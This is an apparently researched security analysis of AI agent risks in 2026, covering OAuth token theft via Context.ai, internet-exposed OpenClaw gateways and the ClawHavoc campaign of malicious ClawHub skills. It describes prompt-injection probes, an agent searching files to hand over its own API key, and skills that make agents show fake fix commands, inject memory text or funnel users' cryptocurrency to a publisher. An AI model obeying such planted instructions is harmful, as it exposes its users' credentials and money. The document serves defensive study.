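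Regular reviews can catch grants that predate the rules or that nobody uses any more. Administrators can see which outside applications have access to their organisation's Google accounts and revoke that access. Trend Micro recommends removing applications that nobody has used for 90 days and investigating those from suppliers that have no business relationship with the company. Context.ai would have been in the second group at Vercel. Neither company has said when the employee made the grant, so it is unclear whether a review would have found it in time.

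Reviews interfere less with people's work than approval does, because people can keep using their tools and have to reconnect one only if the administrator removed it by mistake. The main drawback is the time reviews take the administrator. A grant can also do harm between reviews. An agent that runs every night will never look unused, even if its owner has forgotten about it, so administrators should ask the owner whether it is still needed rather than rely only on the date of last use.

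### Narrower permissions

Even if Vercel had allowed the tool, narrower scopes could have limited what the attacker got from the token. Arcade (2026), which sells software for connecting agents to users' accounts, assigns permissions to each tool separately instead of to the whole application. For example, a tool for sending email requests permission to send messages but not to read the mailbox. A thief with only that token could still do harm by sending messages in the employee's name, but could not search old emails for credentials.

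This approach requires more consent screens, which can hold up an agent while its user is away. Users who see many of these screens may start accepting them without reading them. Even a well-chosen permission can be broad, since an agent looking for one invoice may need to search the whole mailbox.

The benefit can also shrink over time, because someone who uses an agent for many tasks will eventually grant it most of the available permissions. The supplier may then hold nearly as much access as if it had requested everything at the start. Developers can prevent this by letting permissions for occasional tasks expire. For instance, a permission to export a year's worth of files can expire when the export finishes.

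Arcade also lets customers run its software on their own servers, so that a break-in at Arcade would not expose a shared store of tokens. The Context.ai case offers some support for this approach, because Context.ai says its product for businesses ran in customers' own environments and the breach did not affect those installations. But customers who choose this have to maintain and secure the servers themselves, and a small company may do that worse than its supplier would.

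### Tokens that expire or work for only one sender

Shorter token lifetimes help most against the use of old copies, like those in the Gainsight theft. If the refresh token from Context.ai had expired after a week, that would have stopped the attack if the attacker waited several weeks to use it, but not if they used it on the day of the theft. The Codex tests show that even a much shorter lifetime may leave enough time for an automated attack.

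A short token lifetime disrupts some agents more than others. A coding agent that fixes one bug can give up its access when it finishes, and the developer will hardly notice, but an office agent that sorts email every night would stop working until its user logged in again. It therefore makes sense to tie the token's lifetime to the task where the task has a clear end, and to save long-lived tokens for work that continues without the user.

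After the Drift theft, Okta's security chief recommended DPoP, which ties tokens to a cryptographic key. DPoP would have helped here only if the intruder could not also copy Context.ai's key. If the key had been in a hardware security module, a device that uses keys without revealing them, the intruder might still have been able to use the tokens from inside Context.ai's systems. That access would have ended when Context.ai closed those systems in March.

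Tying tokens to a key adds little work for users, because it happens in the background. Developers do most of the work, since they have to manage the keys and make sure that replacing a server doesn't stop agents from working. The service that receives the token also has to support the method, so a supplier like Context.ai cannot introduce it alone.

### Authorisation rules for MCP

Some agents now reach other services through Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, and the protocol's authorisation rules build on OAuth. In the version published in November 2025, an agent program that requests a token has to name the MCP server it will use the token with. That server must reject tokens meant for other services and must not forward the agent's token to them. If an attacker steals a token for one MCP server, these rules should prevent its use on others. The rules also let a server request further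 permissions when they are needed, instead of requesting them all at the start.

MCP's rules would probably not have prevented the theft at Context.ai. They govern the connection between the agent and the MCP server, but a server that works with someone's Google Calendar also needs a separate token from Google, which someone has to store. If one company runs the server for many customers, its database is as attractive a target as Context.ai's was. The protocol requires secure storage, but users have no practical way to check whether the company complies.

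The ban on forwarding tokens makes more work for developers, who have to arrange separate access to each service behind the server. Users may see more consent screens as a result. Authorisation is also optional in the protocol, and the rules do not cover MCP servers that run as local programs on the user's computer. Those servers typically read their credentials from environment variables or settings files, where malware like that found at Context.ai could copy them.

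## OpenClaw on the public internet: what the scans counted

Drift and Context.ai each kept many customers' tokens on their own servers, but OpenClaw keeps each user's credentials on the machine that runs the agent, so a single break-in can't expose every user's accounts. Each user does have to keep strangers out of the gateway, the program that controls the agent. In early 2026, security companies searched the internet for these gateways and found tens of thousands that answered connections from anywhere. Some reports put the number at almost half a million.

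An intruder who gets past the login can use everything the agent can use. In *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz describes a test in which researchers at Bitsight, a security ratings company, asked their own agent for its configuration file. The file did not contain the key to their Anthropic account, so they asked for the key itself. The agent searched the machine's files and environment variables until it found the key.

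### How a private agent becomes reachable

During setup, the user chooses which connections OpenClaw's gateway accepts. "Loopback" accepts only programs on the same computer. "LAN" (local area network) accepts connections through any of the machine's network interfaces. "Tailscale" accepts only devices in a private network the user creates with the Tailscale service. The name LAN suggests a home or office, and on a home computer the router normally blocks connections from outside. But a rented server usually has a public address, so the same option can open the gateway to the whole internet.

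Many people rented a server because they wanted to reach their agent from anywhere and online influencers recommended it. Hunt.io's *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) examined 2,500 addresses with exposed instances and found 98.6% at cloud or hosting companies. Hunt.io, which sells tools for finding malicious servers, concluded that most were deliberate server installations rather than desktop programs left open by accident. That seems right, though someone who deliberately installs an agent on a server may not realise that strangers can reach it.

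A user who chose LAN and then opened the control panel from another computer got an error message. At the time, the panel identified each device by a cryptographic key, and browsers blocked this on an unencrypted page unless the page came from the same machine. The message recommended using Tailscale or opening the page on the server itself. It also included the name of a setting that would let the user in with only a token.

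Cruz found that frustrated users commonly got around the error in one of two ways. Some turned on that setting, which removed the device check. Others installed a reverse proxy, a program that receives visitors' requests and passes them to the gateway. Because the proxy ran on the same machine as the gateway, the gateway treated every visitor as a local user, which could leave the agent open to the internet with no login.

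The gateway accepted login tokens as weak as the single letter "a", which an attacker could guess almost immediately. Versions from before the OpenClaw name could also run without a login. The first version under the new name removed that option, but Bitsight's daily scans showed that the number of instances under the earlier name, Moltbot, kept rising after the change.

Copied instructions can spread weak settings to many users. E2B, which hosts closed environments for AI agents, published a guide to running OpenClaw. Its sample code turned off the device check, accepted connections from the network and used a fixed sample token if the reader had not chosen one. A reader who ran the code unchanged would have a token that anyone could find in the guide. The code's one-hour limit on the environment reduces the danger, but someone who wanted a permanent agent would have to change it.

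### Whether OpenClaw was ever open by default

Reports disagree about whether users had to change anything to expose their agents. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026), following research by the security ratings company SecurityScorecard, said OpenClaw accepted connections on all network interfaces "out of the box". Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* said it accepted only local connections by default.

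OpenClaw's code supports Censys's account. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* (2026) compares SecurityScorecard's report with the code of a February 2026 version. It finds that an ordinary installation accepted only local connections unless the user changed the setting, while the configuration file for Docker Compose, a tool for running containers, opened the gateway to the network. SecurityScorecard's description was therefore accurate for Docker Compose installations but not for ordinary ones.

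The analysis defends the project and gets some things wrong. For example, it says that people have to approve the agent's commands by default, but OpenClaw's own description of its trust model says they do not. Its account of the network settings does match the project's documentation. It allows that versions from before late January may have been more permissive, but Censys described local listening on January 31, when most exposed instances still had the older names. The evidence suggests that ordinary installations listened locally by default throughout.

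The default for containers has changed more than once. OpenClaw's older Docker instructions gave LAN as the default, and the manual steps supplied with version 2026.5.7 selected it explicitly. In September 2026, OpenClaw's settings reference described local listening as the default inside containers too. According to the current version of that reference, *Configuration — gateway*, OpenClaw listens on all interfaces if it detects a container and the user has not chosen a setting. It does this because a container has its own internal network, so a program that listens only locally inside it normally can't receive connections from outside, even from the computer running the container.

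A gateway that listens on all interfaces inside a container is reachable from the internet only if the server also forwards connections to the container. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* says that the standalone image doesn't set up this forwarding. When users set it up themselves, Docker can route traffic around the server's ordinary firewall rules, so they may believe the firewall has closed the gateway when it has not.

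The gateway also will not start on a wider network without a login, a rule the project tightened on January 26, 2026. But this check did not help users who put a proxy in front of the gateway, because the gateway itself was still listening only locally.

### Why the counts differ

Most of the published counts come from companies that sell security products or data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* and The Register's *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* report SecurityScorecard's figures. Censys sells data from its scans of the internet. Etay Maor of Cato Networks, a network security vendor, searched that data in March during an interview with VentureBeat, and CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) searched it a week later. The most recent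 count comes from a Censys report that Sabin (2026) covered for Axios in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | January 31 | Search for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control" | 21,639 instances |
| Hunt.io | February 3 | Search for pages with any of the three product names in the title | About 17,500 instances |
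| Cruz (Bitsight) | January 27 to February 8 | Running total from daily scans of the default port | Over 30,000 distinct instances |
| Infosecurity Magazine (SecurityScorecard) | February 9 | Search by website icons, security certificates and domain names | 40,214 instances on 28,663 addresses |
| The Register (SecurityScorecard) | February | Later total from continuing scans | Over 135,000 instances |
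| VentureBeat (Cato Networks) | March 24 | Live search of Censys data, with no published query | Almost 500,000 instances |
| CyberDesserts | March 31 | Search of Censys data for recent responses on the default port and three nearby ones | 63,070 instances |
| Sabin (Censys) | Published October 13 | Control panels, with no method given | Over 54,000 panels |

Some of the difference is real growth. Censys saw the number rise from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week, and Bitsight's count grew by 177% between January 27 and 28. According to SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, the company's first scan for a newly discovered flaw normally finds the most affected machines, and the number then falls as people install the fix. Here the number rose because people were still installing OpenClaw.

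The scans also counted different things. Bitsight's total includes every distinct instance it saw over 13 days, so an agent that ran for one afternoon counts the same as one that ran throughout. Censys's January figure is a snapshot, but its search left out pages titled "OpenClaw Control", the newest name. The omission probably made little difference, since only 8.8% of the instances Hunt.io found a few days later had that title.

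The choice of port matters more. A port is a number that identifies which program on a computer a connection is for, and OpenClaw uses 18789 by default. Only 47.3% of the exposed instances Hunt.io found were on that port. Most of the rest were on the two standard web ports, often behind a proxy. If that share was typical, scans that checked only the default port missed about half of the exposed instances.

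A count of instances can also exceed the number of machines, because one server may run several agents and a search that includes domain names might count the same agent more than once. SecurityScorecard found about 1.4 instances for each internet address. It updated its public dashboard every 15 minutes, so articles published days apart could give very different figures. The security vendor Penligent cited one report that the dashboard had passed 220,000.

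The figure of almost 500,000 is the hardest to accept. Maor said that the same search had returned 230,000 a week earlier, yet CyberDesserts found only 63,070 instances a week later, also in Censys's data. More than 400,000 agents are very unlikely to have disappeared within a week. It is more plausible that Maor's search included old records or several web addresses for the same server. CyberDesserts searched only four ports, so its figure is probably too low, but even if it missed half of the instances, the total would still be far below 500,000.

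A separate public list had 250,586 entries, according to AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online*. It isn't clear how many of those agents were running at the same time. Cruz traced a widely shared map of "OpenClaw instances" to an unrelated map of terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015.

### Reachable agents and open agents

None of these totals shows how many agents strangers could control. Censys found that most of the instances it could reach required a token, but it did not report how many let visitors in without one or how many tokens were easy to guess.

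SecurityScorecard estimated how many instances had serious known flaws, but the published shares differ. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 63% of deployments were vulnerable and that attackers could run their own commands on 12,812 instances, which is 32% of the 40,214 instances or 45% of the 28,663 addresses. SecurityScorecard's own article puts the vulnerable share at 35.4%. The company may have used different totals or included less serious flaws in the higher share.

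The finding that many instances ran old software is more convincing. In early February, 78% of the instances in SecurityScorecard's data still showed one of the project's earlier names, Clawdbot or Moltbot. The project fixed several serious flaws at the end of January, around the time it was renamed OpenClaw, so most of those instances probably lacked at least some of the fixes.

SecurityScorecard also linked 549 exposed instances to earlier breach activity. SiliconANGLE took this to mean that intruders had already compromised some of these environments. That is possible, but hosting companies reassign addresses, so some of the activity may have involved a previous customer. Even where the activity involved the same machine, the link does not show that the intruder used OpenClaw.

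### Other exposed AI software

OpenClaw is one of many AI products exposed on the public internet. According to Sabin, Censys found nearly 268,000 internet-facing systems running 44 AI products in July 2026, up from about 164,000 in October 2025. The most common was n8n, a program for automating tasks across applications, with nearly 114,000. About 77,000 of those ran versions with at least one recently disclosed critical flaw, although Sabin notes that the findings don't establish whether attackers could exploit them.

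OpenClaw did not exist in October 2025. If Censys included the 54,000 OpenClaw control panels in the July total, they account for about half of the increase.

An earlier preview by Censys (2026) gave higher figures, with over 294,000 addresses running 43 products, up from about 183,000. Censys did not explain why the later figures are lower. In August, it removed some industrial devices from the same preview because they were probably not real, so it may have cleaned up the AI counts in a similar way. The growth is just over 60% in both versions.

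Censys also found 12,520 exposed MCP servers on 8,758 addresses in May 2026, according to Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026). None of them required credentials, so anyone could connect and try their tools. The danger depends on what the tools do. A server that searches public documentation may be open on purpose, while one that reads a company's database should not be open.

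### Evidence of attacks

Attackers look for these systems. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a honeypot, a decoy to attract attackers, on OpenClaw's default port and received the first probes within minutes. Some visitors tried prompt injection. The more skilled ones ignored the language model and sent requests directly to the gateway, trying to bypass its login and run commands. The researchers thought these visitors had read OpenClaw's source code, because every function they tried existed.

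CyberDesserts reports that GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, saw 9,993 IP addresses probing OpenClaw's default port on March 31 and classified 3,282 of them as malicious. Other programs also use that port, so some of the probes may have been aimed at those instead.

SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of attacks, describes similar probes for MCP servers and for the configuration files of AI tools. Some requests were attempts to make a server fetch an internal address at its cloud provider and return a credential for the cloud account. Many agent tools fetch web pages for their users, and an attacker could use this method on any that accept any address from anyone. Administrators who don't run an MCP server can treat such requests in their logs as scanning and block the sender.

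MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attack methods, reports that a security researcher found hundreds of exposed OpenClaw control panels in January 2026. The researcher read credentials for connected applications from the configuration file, then used the chat window to make the agent run its skills and gained full control of the container the agent ran in. The researcher's access shows that strangers could take over real installations.

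The clearest sign of harm to a user is a February 22 listing on a criminal forum, reported by VentureBeat, that offered access to a British chief executive's computer for $25,000. The main attraction was the executive's OpenClaw agent, which kept its conversations, including personal details about family and finances, in unencrypted text files. The seller also promised the company's production database and several credentials. The case shows how much an agent can collect in one place, but VentureBeat does not say how the seller got into the computer, so an exposed gateway may not have been involved.

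### Flaws that also affected private agents

CVE-2026-25253, the flaw that most reports on exposed instances mention, could also be used against an agent that accepted only local connections. If the user clicked a malicious link, an attacker could steal the gateway's token and use it to take over the agent and run commands. Clawspiral's *OpenClaw's Security Crisis* (2026) attributes the flaw to a missing check on which websites could connect to the gateway. The attack could reach a local agent because it used the victim's own browser, which can connect to programs on the same computer.

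OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29. Hunt.io described the flaw as a web page that gave out stored keys without requiring a login, which conflicts with the project's advisory. Hunt.io's claim that all 17,500 instances it found were vulnerable should therefore be treated with caution.

ClawJacked, which Oasis Security disclosed in February 2026, also worked through the browser. A malicious website could connect to a gateway on the visitor's computer and guess its password. The gateway limited failed logins from other machines but not from its own, so the website could keep guessing. Once the website guessed correctly, the gateway accepted it as a trusted local device without asking the user. Users who ran their agent only locally were therefore still at risk if they visited a malicious page. OpenClaw now limits password guesses from web pages even when the browser is on the same machine.

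The two attacks exploited the assumption that anything connecting from the user's own computer is safe, which also caused the proxy problem. The assumption is reasonable for a program that only its owner's software can reach, but a browser runs code from many websites.

The most complete study of OpenClaw's flaws is *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), by Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu of Texas A&M University. It classifies 470 security advisories from January 31 to April 15, 2026. An organised audit produced the first 73 by mid-February. Another 150 followed in the second half of February, while the project was still fixing the first group, and 247 more by mid-April.

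The gateway's connection interface had the most advisories, 121, of which seven were critical and 47 were high severity. Some of those flaws would be easier to exploit on an exposed instance. The code that receives messages from chat apps had almost as many advisories, 119. OpenClaw is supposed to act only on messages from approved senders, but in many cases it identified them by details that can change on the chat platform. An attacker could exploit such a mistake by sending a message, even if the gateway listened only locally.

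The rest concerned areas such as the filter that decides which commands the agent may run (77 advisories), the sandbox (39), and skills and plugins (28). Suwansathit and colleagues also found three advisories for flaws that together let an attacker use one of the model's tool requests to run commands on the host without logging in. Prompt injection can influence those requests, so this attack may not require an exposed gateway either.

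These are counts of reported weaknesses, not of users harmed, and a popular program attracts more researchers to report them. The study is more useful for showing where the flaws were. Only about a quarter were in the gateway interface, so a scan of exposed gateways misses much of the risk.

### Which fixes helped

An attacker could reach an exposed agent without first compromising a supplier, because users had opened the gateway themselves. It gave access to anyone who had the token or appeared to be on the same machine. Strangers could not have connected directly if the gateway had listened only on the local machine. For access from other devices, OpenClaw recommends Tailscale, which keeps the gateway local and handles the outside connection. Censys also mentions using an encrypted tunnel to the server.

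Both require the user to set up each laptop or phone. Many people could have avoided the problem more easily, because OpenClaw can collect messages from some chat apps itself. A user who only wants to send the agent requests from a phone may not need to open the control panel to the internet.

The project has also removed an error that led many users to turn off the device identity check, by letting the control panel identify devices over unencrypted connections. Encryption is still safer, because without it someone on the same network could read the token. The gateway now rejects visitors from a proxy that its owner has not configured, instead of treating them as local.

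Logins are stronger too. Setup creates a random token, and the gateway won't start with a blank token or one of the published examples. It only warns about tokens shorter than 24 characters, so users can still choose a weak one. The option to run without a login has returned, but setup doesn't offer it and the documentation restricts it to trusted local use.

Updates are the main defence against flaws like CVE-2026-25253 and ClawJacked, which attackers can exploit even when OpenClaw accepts only local connections. VentureBeat points out that OpenClaw has no central way to update a company's installations, so someone has to update each one separately. A company may not know where they all are. An employee's agent on a personal cloud account would not appear in a scan of the company's own addresses, even if it had access to work email.

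Applying least privilege to the agent's accounts would reduce the harm from all of these attacks, as well as from malicious skills.

The scans don't clearly show whether the warnings and fixes reduced exposure. CyberDesserts reported a fall of about 53% between February and March, but it compared SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 with a search of Censys's data, so the difference may come from the methods. The Censys counts alone rose from 21,639 in January to 63,070 in March, and the report published in October gave a count of over 54,000. These searches also differed, but their results suggest that exposure grew after the first warnings and then roughly levelled off.

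*Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow* (Geller, 2026) reports that disclosures and hacking campaigns have done little to reduce the amount of important infrastructure left online. The number of exposed OpenClaw instances could stay stable even if careful users closed their gateways, because new users could be opening others. Closing a gateway also removes an agent from the count without changing what it can access, and an agent that remains visible may now have a strong login and current software.

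## ClawHavoc, 2026: malware in OpenClaw's skill registry

A user who kept strangers out of OpenClaw's gateway could still let an attacker in by installing a malicious skill. In late January 2026, attackers began uploading such skills to ClawHub, the project's public registry, and within a week they had uploaded hundreds. They disguised most of them as tools for cryptocurrency trading or social media and used the documentation to persuade users to install a password stealer. The security company Koi named the campaign ClawHavoc.

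According to Snyk's *ToxicSkills*, publishing a skill on ClawHub took only a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least a week old. Nobody reviewed new skills, and publishers did not have to sign them cryptographically. OpenClaw also changed its name twice that week while new users were arriving in large numbers, which probably made it harder for them to tell official tools from imitations.

### The uploads

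On January 27, an account called aslaep123 published a fake trading bot for Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The account's name imitated that of a legitimate user, asleep123. By January 29, attackers had published 28 malicious skills, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026), a report by the researcher Paul McCarty.

A much larger wave began on January 31. One account, hightower6eu, published 354 skills, many of them copies of each other with a few random characters added to the name. There were 28 copies of "auto-updater" alone. Other skills had names like "clawhubb" and "cllawhub", to catch people who mistyped the name of ClawHub's own command-line tool. A second account, sakaen736jih, submitted a new malicious skill every few minutes, probably with a script, according to Bitdefender's *Technical Advisory*. (Bitdefender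 sells antivirus software.)

On February 1, Koi published the findings of its researcher Oren Yomtov, who audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub with the help of an OpenClaw agent and checked every finding. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) lists 341 malicious skills and attributes 335 of them to one campaign. Koi sells software for controlling what employees install, but it published the names of all 341 skills so others could check them.

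Koi excluded the first fake trading bots from ClawHavoc because they used a different fake program as bait. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, a report by the response team of a Chinese antivirus company, treats them as the start of the campaign. Antiy's view seems better because the early and later skills downloaded malware from the same server.

### How the skills persuaded users

A typical skill was advertised as a tool for summarising YouTube videos or tracking a cryptocurrency wallet. Its documentation looked professional and, in the first wave, was 500–700 lines long. Users read under the heading "Prerequisites" that the skill would not work until they had installed another program, with a name such as "openclaw-agent". Windows users had to download an archive from GitHub that was password-protected, so antivirus scanners could not look inside it. Mac users had to paste a command into the Terminal,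 and the command fetched the malware.

Security researchers call this trick ClickFix. The attacker presents a harmful step as a repair or a routine part of setup, and the victim carries it out. Antiy points out that it can work better on technical people than on beginners, because programmers have often had to install extra components to make an AI tool run, while someone who has never used a command line may give up.

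Users could receive these instructions without reading the documentation themselves. Bitdefender describes skills that, on first use, led the agent to show a false error message and a command that would supposedly fix the problem.

A few skills worked without the user's help. Two contained working code for searching Polymarket, with one hidden line that gave the attacker control of the computer whenever the agent ran a search. Another, called rankaj, posed as a weather tool and sent the attacker OpenClaw's configuration file, which can contain the keys to the user's paid AI services.

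Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* reports that, of the malicious skills the company analysed in the first week of February, 54% related to cryptocurrency, 24% related to social media, and 17% were fake updaters and maintenance tools. About 5% imitated tools for Google Workspace, and these could have brought the malware onto company computers.

### What the malware stole

On Macs, most researchers identified the malware as Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. OpenSourceMalware thought it was a new strain of a different stealer. The malware showed a fake request for the system password. It could then collect passwords from the browser and the Mac's own password store, along with cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram chats, documents, and SSH keys for logging in to servers. On Windows, Koi found a trojan that could record keystrokes and capture credentials,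 but the published analyses describe it in less detail.

The instructions covered only these two systems. They would probably not have worked on most of the rented servers where many people ran OpenClaw, because such servers usually run Linux.

Even after a user deleted the skill, the thieves could keep using any stolen password until its owner changed it, and some of the fake updaters also scheduled the malware to run again, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

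### Why the totals differ

Published totals of malicious skills range from 14 to 1,184. The lowest comes from Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub*, which reported OpenSourceMalware's early findings. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) gave a combined total for ClawHub and GitHub.

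| Source | Date in 2026 | Items counted | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware (OpenSourceMalware) | January 27–29 | Skills uploaded to ClawHub | At least 14 |
| ThaiCERT | January 27 to February 1 | Skills on ClawHub and GitHub | Over 230 |
| Koi | February 1 | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | 341 |
| OpenSourceMalware | February 3 | Skills published on ClawHub | 386 |
| Bitdefender | Early February | Skills on ClawHub, which had about 5,000 | Almost 900 |
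| Antiy CERT | February 5 | Packages in ClawHub's historical repository | 1,184 |
| Koi | February 16 | Skills on ClawHub, which had over 10,700 | 824 |

Much of the early increase is real, because the attackers were still uploading skills. Researchers were also still finding earlier uploads. OpenSourceMalware, for example, raised its count for January 27 to 29 from 14 to 28 as it updated its report. Its count of 386 is nominally for the second wave alone, but the breakdown by author includes accounts from the first wave, so it may cover both.

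Antiy's count of 1,184 is the hardest to compare with the others. Antiy drew this count from everything that had ever appeared on ClawHub, including packages since removed. It attributed 677 packages to hightower6eu and 390 to sakaen736jih. OpenSourceMalware and Bitdefender both counted 354 for hightower6eu, and Bitdefender linked 199 skills to sakaen736jih. Antiy does not explain the difference, but it may have counted several versions of the same skill, so it is safer to treat 1,184 as a count of uploads than of different skills.

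A few accounts published most of the skills, so even the lower totals make the campaign look more varied than it was. Guo and colleagues found the same concentration in their collection of 703 malicious skills, where one account published 78% of the 247 that targeted cryptocurrency.

### Was a fifth of the registry malicious?

Articles and research papers often repeat that about 20% of the skills on ClawHub were malicious. The figure probably comes from Bitdefender's advisory, which described almost 900 malicious skills as nearly 20% of all packages. With about 5,000 skills on the registry, the share would be 18%. Bitdefender's other article gives 17% for the skills it analysed in the first week of February, but SecurityBrief UK noted that the company did not disclose how many it had analysed.

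A share close to a fifth is therefore plausible for a few days in early February. Koi's counts give lower shares, 12% on February 1 and under 8% on February 16. The registry grew from fewer than 2,000 skills in January to nearly 50,000 in April, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026).

Later papers applied the 20% to other counts. *SkillGate* (2026) applies it to Antiy's 1,184 packages, which makes little sense because that total includes removed packages and perhaps several versions of one skill. *SKILLLITE* (September 2026) cites Cisco for the claim that over 800 malicious skills made up roughly 20% of the registry. That fits Bitdefender's count from early February, but not Koi's similar count two weeks later, when the registry was twice as large.

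These percentages don't measure the chance that a user would install malware, because an attacker can raise the share of malicious skills by uploading hundreds of copies that nobody uses.

### Downloads and victims

OpenSourceMalware counted almost 7,000 downloads of hightower6eu's skills. Antiy counted 14,285 downloads of 60 packages from another account, moonshine-100rze. Those packages were still available on February 5.

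These download counts don't measure the number of victims, because downloading one of these skills usually did nothing until someone followed the instructions to install the extra program. Researchers and automated scanners also download skills, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the attackers inflated download counts and ratings to rank their skills above legitimate ones.

None of the reports on the campaign measured how many computers the malware infected or how much money the thieves took. Bitdefender's products found hundreds of OpenClaw installations in companies, but Bitdefender did not report how many had a malicious skill. The campaign clearly reached many potential victims, and some very likely followed the instructions, but the number who did could be dozens or thousands.

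### A workshop paper with a lower count

*ClawdPwned*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, found far fewer malicious skills. It checked 2,556 public skills against the OWASP LLM Top 10, a widely used list of security risks in language-model applications, and classified 49 (1.9%) as likely malicious.

Timing may explain the difference from Koi's 341. Excluding malicious skills, *ClawdPwned* had 2,507 skills and Koi had 2,516. This would be consistent with *ClawdPwned* taking its sample just before the mass upload of January 31. Three of the five malicious skills named in its abstract also came from accounts in the first wave.

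The paper also covers harms other than password theft. One skill, buy-anything, collected full credit card details and made purchases by itself. Another inserted an attacker's text into the agent's memory, and a third helped users manipulate Reddit votes with many accounts. Intent is harder to judge in some of these cases, since a shopping skill needs a way to pay.

According to the abstract, 92.4% of malicious skills disclosed sensitive information and 69.6% fetched and ran outside code. No whole number of skills out of 49 gives 92.4%, so these percentages must refer to a larger group. The paper recommends that skills declare the permissions they need, that each skill receive only its own secrets, and that users confirm risky actions one at a time.

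### What ClawHub changed

OpenSourceMalware contacted ClawHub and OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, several times before Steinberger answered. It understood his answer to mean that the team would not remove the malicious skills. By February 3, the project had announced that it had removed them by hand, but Antiy's 60 packages show that it had missed some.

Steinberger also let users report skills. Each user could have up to 20 reports open at once, and ClawHub automatically hid any skill that three different users had reported. The system was quick to introduce, but it depends on users recognising malware, and three hostile accounts could presumably hide a harmless skill.

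The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reported that ClawHub added automatic scanning later in February. When someone publishes a skill, ClawHub checks whether VirusTotal has already analysed an identical copy and, if not, uploads the whole folder. VirusTotal runs its usual malware checks, and a language model reads SKILL.md and the files it refers to, then describes what the skill would do. ClawHub approves skills with a "benign" result, adds a warning to suspicious ones, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans every active skill daily.

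The language model mattered because antivirus software had little to detect. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a "Yahoo Finance" skill from hightower6eu that no antivirus engine flagged. The folder contained almost no code, only instructions to download a program from elsewhere. The model flagged the skill because those instructions had users run code from an untrusted source.

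OpenClaw warned that the scans were "not a silver bullet", since they can miss harmful instructions written in ordinary language. A daily rescan can also miss an attack, because an attacker can change the program or web page a skill links to without changing the skill's own files.

### The registry after February

Attackers adapted to the scans by keeping the malware out of the skills themselves. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes more than 40 skills that lured users to convincing fake websites, which hosted the malware.

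Unit 42 studied the registry from February to May and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two of them, published on May 17, posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView and used nearly the same fake prerequisite as the original campaign, with a new server and a different stealer. One had passed ClawHub's checks and the other had no verdict. Worryingly, the scans missed a technique that researchers had documented more than 300 times in February.

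A third skill hid its malware in a file too large for many scanners to process. The security company JFrog exposed it in March, but it was still available in mid-May. Of the remaining two, which contained no password stealer, one made the agent recommend financial products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The other directed agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet to launch a new token, which the publisher could buy first at the lowest price. ClawHub deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Palo Alto Networks now sells Koi's product, so it benefits from concern about skills, but the registry did act on these specific cases.

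By then ClawHub was using more than one scanner. A system called ClawScan uses a language model to give each skill a final verdict, based on results from VirusTotal, from a search for dangerous patterns in the files, and from SkillSpector, an NVIDIA tool that looks for instructions giving an agent too much power. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, covers the results for 67,453 skills on May 31. ClawScan had classed 206 as malicious (0.3%) and 25,504 as suspicious (38%).

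Of the skills that at least one of the three scanners flagged, 82% were flagged by only one. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills and SkillSpector only 14, but SkillSpector flagged three quarters of the suspicious ones. Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw and NVIDIA, conclude that the tools detect different dangers and that a registry needs several of them. That seems right, but if more than a third of skills carry a warning, many users will probably learn to ignore the warnings.

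The 0.3% suggests that malicious skills were a much smaller share of what ClawHub listed in May than in early February. It does not show how common malware was on the registry, because the verdicts are automatic, nobody had checked most of them by hand, and Unit 42 found malicious skills that had passed. A study of 98,380 skills from several registries, discussed in the next section, also found a low rate.

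On June 1, ClawHub announced a partnership with NVIDIA, whose SkillSpector tool it was already using. The partnership also covers documentation of what each skill does. That month ClawHub also dealt with listings whose names looked official. Underhill (2026), in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*, calls this practice scope squatting. DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, a machine-written news brief, counts 23 such listings out of 1,508 and reports no evidence of malicious code in them. According to the brief, ClawHub tightened its rules on who may use such names on June 17 and had removed the listings by June 19. The registry has proposed signing skills cryptographically but had not started doing so by the end of May.

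Unit 42 studied a period when VirusTotal and ClawScan were the main checks, so its findings don't show how much NVIDIA's tool adds. In June, CERT-EU, which handles computer security for EU institutions, described a separate attack through a skill called DeepSeek-Claw, according to *SKILLLITE*.

### Which controls would have helped

Users trusted the malicious skills because they were on ClawHub and had convincing documentation. Following the setup steps gave the malware the same access to the computer that the user had.

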